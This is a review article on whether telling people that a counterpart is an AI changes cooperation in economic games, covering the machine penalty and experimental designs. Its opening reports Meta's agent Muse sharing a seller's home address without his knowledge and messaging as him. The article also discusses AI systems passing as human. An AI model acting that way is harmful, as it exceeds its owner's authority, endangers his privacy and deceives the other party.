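# Does Knowing Whether a Counterpart Is Human or AI Change Cooperation, and What Does It Cost to Find Out?

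## How disclosure and cooperation are studied

People increasingly bargain, trade and work with counterparts that may be human or AI, and often they cannot tell which. Researchers who study disclosure examine how people treat a counterpart when they know what it is, when they do not know, and when someone has misled them. They draw on behavioural economics, social psychology and computer science, and most of their evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers play simple games for money.

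The same situation arose outside the laboratory during a sale in Toronto in September 2026. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and put Meta's AI agent Muse in charge of the listing, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026). Without Robb's knowledge, Muse struck a deal with a buyer, sent him Robb's home address and, when he arrived late at night, replied from Robb's account that it was there. The buyer, who had brought his wife and daughter, gave up after twenty minutes. He told the Guardian that he had believed throughout that he was talking to Robb, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026).

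Muse acted as an AI delegate, which makes decisions for a person who receives the payoff. Companies already sell AI delegates that bargain. The car-shopping service CarEdge charges $40 a month for an AI that haggles with dealers from anonymous email addresses and phone numbers, according to Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025).

The first question is whether the buyer would have acted differently had he known that an AI was answering, perhaps by offering less or by asking for Robb's own confirmation before setting out. The second is how much money, delay or awkwardness he would have accepted to find out. The second depends on the first, because learning whether a counterpart is human or AI improves a person's bargain only if some answer would change what that person does.

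### Four games and what counts as cooperation in each

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, use "cooperation" to mean actions that support a joint outcome, whatever the motives behind them. Researchers can therefore apply the same measure to people and programs without first deciding what a program intends. Four games recur in the experiments, all of which Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) list among the standard models of cooperation in *Human-machine social systems*.

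The prisoner's dilemma is the plainest case of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used these payoffs, with the row player's points first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Player defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

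If the two players meet only once, each earns more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (37 instead of 30) or defects (17 instead of 0). Two selfish players therefore get 17 each, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating. Experimenters measure cooperation in the one-shot game as the share of players who choose to cooperate.

Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, each round led to another with probability 0.8, which gives five rounds on average. Suppose the other player follows "grim trigger", cooperating until their partner defects and then defecting for good. Steady cooperation against that player earns an expected 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points. Defecting at once earns 37 points and then 17 in every later round, for an expected total of 37 + 0.8 × 17 / (1 − 0.8) = 105. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever the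 chance of another round is at least (37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 0.35. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by cooperating alone. Which outcome occurs depends on what each player expects of the other, and a "human" or "AI" label can change those expectations before the first move.

Researchers measure cooperation in the repeated game by counting either the rounds in which the participant cooperates or the rounds in which both players do. Joint cooperation rises when the counterpart becomes more generous, even if the participant changes nothing, so this measure can make a cooperative AI look better at eliciting cooperation than it is.

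In the public goods game each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally. Take, for example, a group of four and a multiplier of 1.5. A player with endowment e who contributes c then earns

payoff = e − c + (1.5 / 4) × (sum of all four contributions).

Each point contributed returns 1.5 points to the group, of which the contributor gets 0.375. If four players each start with 20 points, for example, they earn 30 each when everyone contributes everything. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free-rider earns 42.5 and the others earn 22.5 each. Cooperation is measured by the amount contributed, so it can be partial. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) compared contributions in groups with a teammate labelled human and groups with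 one labelled AI.

The trust game has two moves. A sender with endowment e passes an amount x to a receiver, the experimenter (in the usual version) triples it, and the receiver hands back an amount y:

sender's payoff = e − x + y; receiver's payoff = 3x − y.

The trust game measures cooperation in two ways. The amount sent shows trust, and the share returned shows trustworthiness. The sender has to predict what the receiver will do, but the receiver already knows what the sender did. So if an AI label lowers the amount returned in a game played only once, the cause cannot be that the receiver expected worse behaviour from the sender.

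In the ultimatum game a proposer offers a responder x out of, say, 10 points:

accept: proposer gets 10 − x, responder gets x; reject: both get 0.

A responder who cared only about points would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low offers. A larger offer counts as more cooperative, and the lowest offer a responder will accept indicates what that responder thinks is fair. This is more bargaining than a strict social dilemma, but it includes the terms of a deal, which the prisoner's dilemma leaves out. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) extended the idea to groups of three. Any two players could agree on a split of 12 points and leave the third with nothing, so a group could treat a member badly by excluding them or by offering them poor terms.

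### What a person may know about the counterpart

Disclosure means telling a person truthfully, before or during the interaction, that the counterpart is an AI. Anwar and Georgalos's instructions described the partner as a chatbot powered by a large language model. The European Union's AI Act legally requires this general kind of notice.

An experimenter or a counterpart can also tell a person something false. Godazgar and colleagues used only human players but presented some of them to the others as AI, then debriefed everyone at the end. In ordinary life, the more familiar falsehood is an AI passing as a person. Muse came close to that when it sent a message from Robb's account saying it was "here".

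Under hidden identity, people are not told whether the counterpart is human or AI, but they still form a belief about it. The Toronto buyer assumed he was dealing with a man, whereas most participants in an auction experiment by Ferraz and Houf (2026), reported in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, guessed that they had faced an AI. Because people who are told nothing can be nearly certain of a human in one setting and strongly suspect a machine in another, results from the two settings may differ. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) treats the unknown partner as a separate condition, alongside partners stated to be human or AI.

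Another condition is open uncertainty, in which researchers tell participants that their counterpart may be an AI. Ferraz and Houf gave some participants an even chance of facing a human or an AI opponent. Tsvetkova and colleagues argue that merely suspecting that a counterpart is a machine can change what people do, even when no machine is present.

Finally, a person may be able to find out at a cost. The buyer could have asked for a phone call with Robb. That would have been an identity check, an action by which one party learns whether the other is human or AI. Chatting for longer is a weak check because people are poor at detecting AI from conversation. The cost can also fall on the counterpart, who may supply identity proof, meaning evidence that it is human or evidence of which AI system it is.

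The wording of a label matters too, because participants react to a particular description of AI. Ferraz and Houf distinguished "an AI" from one trained to imitate humans and one trained to play optimally. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the supposed AI players were independent agents and told others that they were delegates for a human. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) gave both human and AI partners a gender.

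### Separating the label from the conduct

An AI counterpart usually differs from a human one in both its label and its conduct. The label effect is the change in people's behaviour caused by the label alone, with the counterpart's conduct held fixed. The conduct effect is the change caused by the counterpart's conduct, with the label held fixed. Ferraz and Houf call these the "information effect" and the "opponent effect", and note that the distinction should matter to companies because the first depends on how a system is described and the second on how it is built.

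The standard way to measure both comes from Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either another person or a bot, a program that takes a player's place. The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++. Independently of who the partner was, the researchers told participants that it was a human or that it was a bot:

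| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Faces a human** | A: true label (170 people) | B: false label (180 people) |
| **Faces a bot** | C: false label (160 people) | D: true label (188 people) |

Let each letter stand for the cooperation rate in its cell. B − A is then the label effect when the partner acts like a human, and D − C is the label effect when it acts like this bot. The conduct effect is C − A under a human label and D − B under a bot label. An experimenter who fills only the two truthful cells can compute D − A and nothing else, and that difference is a sum:

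D − A = (B − A) + (D − B).

Suppose people cooperate 45% of the time in both truthful cells, A and D. Perhaps neither the label nor the partner's conduct matters. Or perhaps the bot label lowers cooperation by ten percentage points and the bot's skilful play raises it by ten. The truthful cells would show the same result in either case.

Even the full table has a weakness in repeated games. "Conduct held fixed" can only mean that the same program is running, because a program that learns will respond to how people treat it. S++ keeps a running estimate of the payoff it can expect, and a lower estimate makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that this estimate fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, so those people gradually faced a somewhat different bot. The researchers could avoid this problem in the opening rounds by comparing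 participants whose partners had so far made the same moves.

Some studies keep the type of counterpart the same and vary only the label, which is enough to measure the label's effect. Godazgar and colleagues compared people labelled as human with people labelled as AI. The 2,234 participants saw the others' labels but never their own, so any gap in earnings began with how the others responded to the label. This design cannot show how a real AI would bargain. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* used a computer player whose label changed while its behavior stayed the same.

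Cells B and C both require lying to participants, which many experimental economists refuse to do, partly because participants who expect lies stop believing instructions. The simplest design without deception uses only cells A and D. Anwar and Georgalos's comparison of partners uses this design. It measures what happens when an openly labelled AI replaces an openly labelled human, which may be exactly what an employer wants to know. However, the partner's label and conduct change together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

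Researchers can also study disclosure without deception by withholding information from some participants. *Creative destruction* (2026) used an experimental market in which some consumers learned whether a computer game came from a participant working with an AI or from an AI on its own. Others learned only that it came from another participant's survey. Comparing games of the same origin across the two groups isolates the effect of disclosure. However, the baseline depends on what the uninformed group believed, so the comparison measures the effect of telling people the origin rather than leaving them to guess, which need not equal D − C.

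Ferraz and Houf went further by using true statements of uncertainty. "Human or AI" is accurate whichever opponent turns up, so the same description can sit above different opponents, and the same opponent can appear under several descriptions. Their 1,395 participants played 30 rounds of an auction in which both bidders pay their bids and only the higher bidder wins the prize. The analysis fits

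outcome = α + β × (opponent actually faced) + γ × (opponents named as possible) + error,

where β captures conduct and γ captures the label. Some combinations stay empty, since nobody who is sure of facing an AI can honestly meet a human. The equation also treats "a human" and "a human or an AI" as the same mention of a human, so γ blends certainty with mere possibility. And because it adds the two effects together, it cannot reveal whether a label weighs more heavily on one kind of opponent than on another.

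Deception-free designs lack cells B and C. This matters little for evaluating a rule of honest disclosure, because such a rule never puts anyone in those cells. But measuring what an AI gains by passing as human requires cell C.

### The machine penalty and three views of disclosure

Anwar and Georgalos trace the term "machine penalty" to work by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff in 2024. It refers to the lower cooperation or worse terms that a counterpart receives when it is labelled as AI. Depending on the game, it may be a defection, a smaller contribution, a less generous offer or exclusion from the deal. In the table, it is a negative label effect, meaning that B is lower than A or D is lower than C. Researchers also apply the term to comparisons of A with D, but these require some caution because good conduct by the AI can offset a penalty that is still present.

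There are three competing views on how disclosure affects cooperation. The first is that disclosure lowers cooperation because people treat a counterpart worse once they know it is an AI, even when it behaves well. The second is that people respond mainly to what a counterpart does and says, and the label matters little by comparison. The third is that disclosure lets people learn which kind of counterpart treats them well and choose that kind as a partner.

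## The view that disclosure lowers cooperation

The first view holds that a truthful label can prevent cooperation that would have benefited both parties, because one of them learns that the other is an AI. The claim goes back to a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, published during an argument over Google Duplex, a voice assistant that booked restaurant tables by phone and said "um" like a person. Some critics wanted Duplex to identify itself before every conversation, and the researchers asked what would be lost by such disclosure.

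### The transparency–efficiency tradeoff

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 46% of the time with the bot and 41% of the time with another person, counting both participants who were told the truth about their partner and those who were misled. The gap grew over the game because cooperation between people declined, while the bot kept its partners' cooperation steady by rewarding cooperation, tolerating occasional defections and punishing long runs of them.

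The bot label, by contrast, lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. If the two effects simply add, the bot's play raises cooperation by five points and the label lowers it by ten, so a labelled bot gets about five points less cooperation than a human known to be human. The results roughly fit this. Cooperation was highest with a bot passing as human, followed by cooperation between two people who knew they were both people. It was lowest with the openly labelled bot until late in the game, when cooperation between people had fallen to the same level. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this the transparency–efficiency tradeoff, in which a designer has to choose between making the bot open about what it is and making it as good as possible at eliciting cooperation.

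They found no reliable gap in round 1. In round 2, the odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) were about 1.6 times as high under a human label as under a bot label, comparing partners who had made the same first move. In round 3 the ratio was about 1.5. The round 1 estimate was 1.1, with an uncertainty range from about 0.85 to 1.5, so a penalty nearly as large as the later ones could have been there from the first move. The results therefore don't establish that people start out open-minded and then judge a bot more harshly for the same behaviour. The partner's first move had a larger effect on round 2 than the label did. In the same regressions, a partner who cooperated in round 1 raised the odds of cooperation in round 2 by a factor of about 2.7.

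### The penalty in other games

The bot in that experiment played one game and could not talk. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) put ChatGPT in a similar position across five games. Three were the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and an all-or-nothing trust game. The fourth was the stag hunt, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma except that nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. In the fifth, a coordination game, two players each picked one of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one.

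About 2,900 people played. In every interaction, the January 2023 version of ChatGPT could decide on behalf of one player, who kept whatever ChatGPT earned. In the open treatments, the other player answered each question twice, once assuming the partner decided and once assuming ChatGPT did. Sometimes chance determined which case applied, and sometimes the partner chose whether to delegate. Nobody got feedback between games, so the gap between a person's two answers comes from the label and not from having seen ChatGPT and people behave differently.

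| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Send money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned after being trusted (of 6 points) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Amount offered in the ultimatum game (of 10 points) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

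Every row shows a difference in the same direction. An index that averages the decisions on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.69 towards people and 0.65 towards ChatGPT when chance decided who was in charge. The gap was twice as wide, 0.71 against 0.63, when the partner had chosen whether to delegate. The differences are modest, and the method may inflate them a little, because answering the same question twice on one form, once for a human and once for an AI, tends to encourage different answers.

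Godazgar and colleagues avoided that problem in their three-player bargaining game by giving each player fixed opponents, who were all human regardless of label. In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labeled as human.

That gap has two sources: exclusion from agreements and worse terms within them. Players with an AI label were included in the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for the others, and when included they received £0.873, compared with £0.996. The researchers attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms and 29% to exclusion. The worse terms appeared in the opening offers, where human-labelled players facing one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 of the 12 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Even when all three players joined the same deal, those with an AI label received a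 smaller share. A rule that guaranteed AI delegates a place in negotiations would therefore leave most of the gap in place.

The gap also depended on how many of the three players had AI labels. It was £0.117 a round when two did and £0.223 when only one did.

### Attempts to remove the penalty

If the penalty came from a misunderstanding, information ought to reduce it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told 190 further participants that they were playing with a bot and that, according to the data, players did better when they treated it like a person. These participants cooperated about as much as people who knew they faced a bot but had received no advice. One sentence of advice before a game is a weak treatment, and participants might reasonably doubt it, but they then had 50 rounds in which to find out that it was true.

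Dvorak and colleagues tried making ChatGPT more like the person it stood in for. Players answered seven either-or questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided as someone with those preferences would. Their counterparts knew this but treated ChatGPT no better. They said its decisions resembled the other person's more closely, but not closely enough to represent that person adequately. Earlier experience with ChatGPT also made no significant difference to the payoff loss.

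Godazgar and colleagues found no clear change in the earnings gap over ten rounds of the bargaining game with the same opponents. The supposed AIs were actually people, and players had ten chances to notice that they bargained like people, but kept paying them less.

The most practical remedy would be to remind everyone that a person stands behind the AI. In the bargaining game, the gap was £0.160 when the instructions described the AI players as independent agents and £0.148 when they described them as delegates. The researchers found no effect of the description, but this didn't show that there was none, so they also ran an equivalence test. They had decided in advance on the smallest change that would matter, about £0.071 a round. The two descriptions would count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the change lay within that distance of zero. The interval ran from −£0.072 to +£0.057,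 so the test fell short of showing equivalence by a tenth of a penny (p = 0.051).

The test is therefore inconclusive, and its result depends on how the limit is set. If the limit is based on the spread of payoffs in single rounds instead of the spread of players' averages, it widens and the test passes easily. Even at the most favourable end of the interval, though, describing the AI as a delegate would remove only about half of the gap.

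These failures are a good part of the case against disclosure, because they suggest that an honest operator cannot remove the penalty just by explaining. But they do not show that the penalty is universal. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, for example, reports that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation and the partner's label did not.

### When delegation is hidden

The penalty disappeared in the hidden treatments of Dvorak and colleagues, where a partner could delegate a decision to ChatGPT without the other player finding out. The other player knew this was possible and made one decision that applied to both cases. The payoff index was 0.71, no lower than the 0.69 for decisions toward a known human. In every game, people behaved as though they were playing with a person, even though they told the researchers afterwards that they expected others to delegate.

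Players delegated 41% of their decisions when delegation was hidden and 38% when it was open. When it was hidden, the share ranged from 28% in the stag hunt to 55% for the decision whether to trust. The three-point difference is small but fits the idea that people foresee a penalty for delegating openly and avoid it. The overall level is harder to interpret, because players who delegated also avoided having to write a justification.

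The researchers showed 647 outside raters pairs of decisions, one made by a human and one by ChatGPT, and paid them for spotting the AI. The raters beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time because ChatGPT always cooperated and people sometimes did not. In the other four games they did no better than chance, and in one of these, the coordination game, they did worse. When the raters also saw written justifications, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game, as they could recognize ChatGPT by its technical language about expected payoffs. That model is nearly four years old, so its wording is a poor guide to how recent models write.

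People in these games cooperated less when delegation to an AI was disclosed, but not when it was hidden, and it was hard to tell from the decisions themselves whether an AI had made them. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that a transparency rule needs to be paired with measures that raise public trust in AI, such as independent testing. They also caution that their results may not apply to repeated interactions, in which people could correct mistaken ideas about how an AI behaves.

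### Lost value or a transfer

A colder decision can do two different things. It can shrink the total that the parties earn between them, or it can leave the total alone and move money from one to the other. Only the first destroys value. The payoffs that Dvorak and colleagues used make it possible to separate the two, at least for a partner who cooperates:

| Colder decision | Person who makes it | Other party | Total |
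|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in the prisoner's dilemma | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Defect in the stag hunt | −3 | −7 | −10 |
| Withhold 2 points in the trust game, where y would have come back | 2 − y | y − 6 | −4 |
| Return one point less after being trusted | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Offer one point less, and the other accepts | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Miss the planet that the partner picked | −3 | −3 | −6 |

The stag hunt is the best example for the view that disclosure lowers cooperation. ChatGPT always cooperated there, so people who didn't cooperate because they knew they were playing an AI lowered their own payoff as well as that of the person it represented. The drop in cooperation from 76% to 70% lowers the pair's expected total from 13.6 points to 13.0, or about 4%.

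In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the label mostly transferred earnings from one player to the other. With ChatGPT always cooperating, the fall in cooperation from 56% to 49% lowers the total payoff from 9.56 points to 9.49, less than 1%. The person behind ChatGPT loses 0.28 points on average, and three quarters of that goes to the other player, who defects more often. Lower offers in the ultimatum game were also mostly a transfer, since ChatGPT tended to accept them.

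The trust game result is harder to judge. Sending money creates four points, so the drop in sending from 74% to 62% reduces the pair's total by nearly 4%. But ChatGPT returned little when people trusted it, so a sender who learned they were playing with ChatGPT and kept the money was often better off, even though the two players together had less.

These sums are much smaller than the headline figure from the same experiment. The 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, put the loss in expected payoffs at 6%, ranging from about 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. It calculated these losses by pairing the decisions people had made when playing against ChatGPT, as if two humans were playing and each thought the other was an AI. The calculation did not include ChatGPT's own moves.

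In the published version, which includes them, ChatGPT's involvement raised average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game. It lowered payoffs in the coordination game, where ChatGPT seldom chose the popular planet. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who each cooperate 56% of the time can expect 8.73 points between them, less than the 9.49 that a person and an openly labelled ChatGPT would earn. The fair test of disclosure compares the same AI with and without its label, and the label still lowers the total, but here it reduced the gain from ChatGPT's involvement without turning it into a loss.

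The bargaining experiment comes out almost entirely as a transfer. Its players always divided the same 12 points, and the only ways to lose value were to delay, which shrank what each point was worth, or to reach no agreement at all. Adding up the average payoffs that Godazgar and colleagues report gives about £2.42 a round for a group with three human labels and £2.42 for a group with one AI label. In the second kind of group the player with the AI label earned 15 pence less than a member of an all-human group, and the other two earned about 8 pence more each. With two AI labels the total was £2.39. Only groups in which everyone had an AI label hint at real waste, at £2.30, and the uncertainty ranges around the average payoffs in all-AI and all-human groups overlap. (The totals are approximate, because some groups had fewer than three players whose data the researchers could use.)

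The 2019 experiment remains the best evidence on lost joint value over a longer relationship. If a bot rewards cooperation and punishes prolonged defection, people who treat it coldly will eventually earn less. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.58 when they played bots and 0.52 when they played humans. These correlations fit the argument but don't prove it, because a participant who happened to get a cooperative partner would both cooperate more and earn more.

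A broader review also suggests that the penalty falls mainly on generosity. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, pooled 146 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones that performed equally well. People were clearly less generous to the artificial partners, by 0.65 standard deviations. A typical measure was the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say, so keeping more changes who gets the money but not the total. Strategic choices in economic games differed by only 0.09 standard deviations and trusting behaviour by 0.02, and neither difference was reliable. The literature search ended in February 2024, so the average excludes the published results on ChatGPT and the bargaining experiment.

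Commercial evidence needs the same scrutiny. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of an AI sales agent, treats it as established that early disclosure reduces purchases. A lost sale destroys value if the customer would have been happy with the product, but otherwise it may have saved them money. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, which is even harder to see as a loss to them.

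### Consent to being deceived

Even if disclosure sometimes leaves both sides worse off, that would not by itself entitle an operator to hide the AI. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with a machine must decide for themselves whether to allow this, because deciding for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. But people cannot decide one encounter at a time, because a bot that asks for permission to pass as human has already revealed that it is a bot. They would have to consent beforehand to a general policy that allows machines to deceive people in certain settings.

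The researchers compare such a policy with blind auditions. Major orchestras had musicians play out of the jury's sight, mainly to reduce discrimination against women, and this also helped them hire better players whom prejudice would have kept out. People can evidently agree to know less about someone in return for a better result. But the researchers see a limit to the comparison. Blind auditions served both fairness and efficiency, whereas nobody owes fairness to a bot, and hiding that a counterpart is a bot may conflict with respect for the person dealing with it.

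The analogy is also weak because an audition jury knows that the screen is there and what it conceals. The jury is told nothing false about the performer, whereas the 2019 bot was falsely labelled as human. The hidden treatment of Dvorak and colleagues is much closer to an audition screen, because its players knew that ChatGPT might be deciding. They still behaved as they did towards people. If that result held outside one-shot games, a general notice that a counterpart may be an AI could preserve cooperation without deceiving anyone, which would largely resolve the puzzle about consent.

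The law has since moved towards plain disclosure. The EU AI Act's transparency duties for systems that interact with people have applied since 2 August 2026. The sales agents in *Selling in the Wild* identified themselves as AI in their greeting, in line with those duties and with California's bot disclosure law.

Whether people would agree to a policy of deception, if the law allowed one, should depend on who is worse off when they learn the truth. In the stag hunt, a player whom a false label persuaded to cooperate with ChatGPT would have earned 8 points instead of 5, and could sensibly have agreed to the deception in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same player would have lost 3 points because of the false label, and the person behind ChatGPT would have benefited. In the bargaining game, the players with human labels gained from knowing, or thinking they knew, which of their opponents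 was an AI.

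## The view that conduct and communication matter more than the label

Most of the experiments used to argue against disclosure gave people little information about their counterpart beyond the label. The 2019 bot could not talk, and the people who dealt with ChatGPT saw none of its decisions between games. On the second view, people rely on the label because they know little else. The label should matter much less when they can talk to an AI, watch how it behaves, or see only what a whole group has done.

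This view can be right even if there is a machine penalty, but only if the AI's behaviour changes cooperation by more than the label does. An operator could then disclose the AI and still make up the lost cooperation. The three-player bargaining experiment counts somewhat against this view, because ten rounds of ordinary human bargaining did not clearly narrow the gap. Much of the evidence for it comes from games in which the AI could hold a conversation.

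### What one conversation changes

Crandall and colleagues reported an early result of this kind in *Cooperating with Machines* (2018). Their program could send its partner ready-made remarks, which roughly doubled mutual cooperation and brought it to about the level two people reach, according to Anwar and Georgalos.

Anwar and Georgalos replaced the ready-made remarks with free conversation. Their 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Three groups knew they were playing against GPT-5.2, which had no memory of earlier games. One of these groups could not chat, one could chat for three minutes before the first round of each game, and one could chat for two minutes before every round. A fourth group played against other participants and chatted before every round.

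| Partner | Chat | Participant cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% | 45% |
| AI | Before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Human | Before every round | 76% | 69% |

One conversation raised participants' cooperation by 35 percentage points, and talking again before every round added less than one point. All three AI groups had the same label, so the label cannot explain the difference. For comparison, the bot label lowered cooperation by about ten points in the 2019 experiment.

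Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because the AI rarely caused cooperation to break down. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more, whatever the chat schedule. When cooperation broke down after a chat, the participant had usually defected first. Cooperation between two people needs more repair, and in an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) with the same payoffs but some noise in what players observed, continued chat between humans added about 11 points to the effect of a single exchange.

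But GPT-5.2 opened just as cooperatively in the group without chat, and people there cooperated only half the time. In 99.6% of the games where cooperation broke down, the person defected first. The AI's good conduct alone was evidently not enough. People seem to have also needed some assurance about what the AI would do, or perhaps a promise of their own to keep.

Participants who could chat before every round cooperated about eight points more with the AI than with a person. That difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to three points in the last three games. Joint cooperation was 14 points higher with the AI, but that measure also includes how reliably the AI itself cooperated.

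It is harder to tell whether conversation removed a machine penalty, because no humans played each other without chat. People might have cooperated with a silent human more than 49% of the time, in which case talking closed the gap, or there might have been no gap to close. The groups also played at different universities, the AI groups with chat in Lancaster and the other two groups in Birmingham. A difference between the student populations could produce an eight-point effect, though hardly a 35-point one. The human pairs also had only 40 seconds to talk, while the AI groups had longer to allow for the AI's slower replies.

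### Less reciprocity with the AI

People who cooperated about as much with the AI as with a person may still have been following a different strategy. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which mix of six standard strategies best fitted each group's choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. Among players who chatted with a human before every round, an estimated 40% used tit-for-tat, the most common strategy, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The estimate for players facing the AI was zero. Their most common strategy was to cooperate whatever the partner did, used by an estimated 40% of them, compared with 15% of those facing a human.

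These estimates are less certain than they appear. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators make the same moves until somebody defects, and only 16% of rounds came after a defection in the group that chatted with the AI before every round. The drop in tit-for-tat is statistically significant, but the rise in unconditional cooperation falls just short of significance (p = 0.062). Strategies that respond to defection still make up slightly over half of the estimated play against the AI.

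If the shift to unconditional cooperation is real, it does no harm with a partner like GPT-5.2, which rarely defected first, but it would leave people exposed to an AI that talked just as pleasantly and then exploited them. Anwar and Georgalos used one model with one set of instructions, so their results cannot show how quickly people would notice the exploitation.

### A fair AI and a kind one

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, varied the AI's character while keeping its label fixed. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities and told half of them truthfully whether they were playing with humans or with "intelligent machines". Each student played ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, after the two had exchanged four short messages. If both players cooperated, they earned 70 points each, and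 if both defected, they earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator earned 10.

The AI agents were all GPT-4, distinguished by a few lines of instructions. The cooperative agent was told to care about its partner's payoff as well as its own, and the selfish agent only about its own. The fair agent was told to put its own payoff first while also caring about fairness and about its partner. None was told to cooperate, defect or keep its word.

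| Partner | Agreed to cooperate | Participant then broke the promise | Partner broke the promise | Participant's cooperation, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair AI | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | −3.8 points |
| Cooperative AI | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | −16.9 points |
| Selfish AI | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | −26.5 points |

Only the fair agent drew nearly as much cooperation as a human partner, the result that gives the journal version its title, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. The 3.8-point shortfall is not statistically significant, but its uncertainty range runs from 13 points less cooperation to 5 points more, which does not rule out a penalty as large as the one in 2019.

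The columns on promises show that participants broke their word to the fair AI more often than to people, but the fair AI offset much of this by securing more agreements. Multiplying the share of rounds with an agreement by the share of participants who kept it gives about 41% with a human partner and 38% with the fair AI, a difference that accounts for nearly all of the measured gap. If the fair AI had reached agreements only as often as humans did, its 38% would have been about 33%.

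Participants were less honest with the fair AI than with each other, even though it kept nine promises in ten and humans kept little more than half. The AI label probably reduced cooperation about as much as the AI's better conduct raised it. This suggests that an operator can disclose an AI without losing cooperation, but the AI has to behave better than a person to be treated about as well.

The poor result for the cooperative agent is more surprising, since it never broke a promise. Participants also had the least to gain by defecting against it, because defecting gains 10 points against a partner who is certain to cooperate and 30 against one who defects. Yet they defected against it more often than against the fair agent. They rated the cooperative agent as the most trustworthy partner but as less intelligent than the fair agent or a human. In the AI groups, ratings of intelligence predicted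 cooperation, while ratings of trustworthiness did not.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to participants' sense of what is normal. They paid participants to guess how often others in their group had cooperated. The average guess was 54% with the fair agent, 39% with the cooperative one, 37% between humans and 22% with the selfish agent. These guesses predicted a participant's own cooperation better than any rating of the partner did. On this account, people reciprocate when an AI is willing to cooperate and also ready to stop, as they would with a similar person, but many think it is acceptable to exploit an AI that always gives way.

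They also suggest that an occasional broken promise helps. Their fitted curve peaks where an agent breaks about one promise in six, but cooperation there is only about 37%, compared with 32% for agents that break none. Every cooperative agent is at the zero end of the curve, so much of the rise may only reflect the difference between the two characters. To show a benefit, an experiment would have to vary promise-breaking alone.

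The labelled groups are also hard to compare because they were not all in the same city. Those that played with humans, cooperative agents and selfish agents were in Kunming, while the fair-agent group was in Xi'an. The only AI that did not face a penalty was therefore also the only one that played with students in a different city. In a second version of the experiment, participants knew only that a partner might be human or machine. The human and fair-agent groups in that version were both in Xi'an, and their cooperation differed by about two points. This supports the idea that people respond well to the fair agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show what effect the label has.

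The cleanest comparison of conduct is between the two labelled AI groups in Kunming, which saw the same label. Participants cooperated about ten points more with the cooperative agent than with the selfish one (p = 0.037). This is good evidence that conduct matters, but because the difference is about as large as the label effect from 2019, it is weaker evidence that conduct matters more than the label.

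### Whether norms extend to machines

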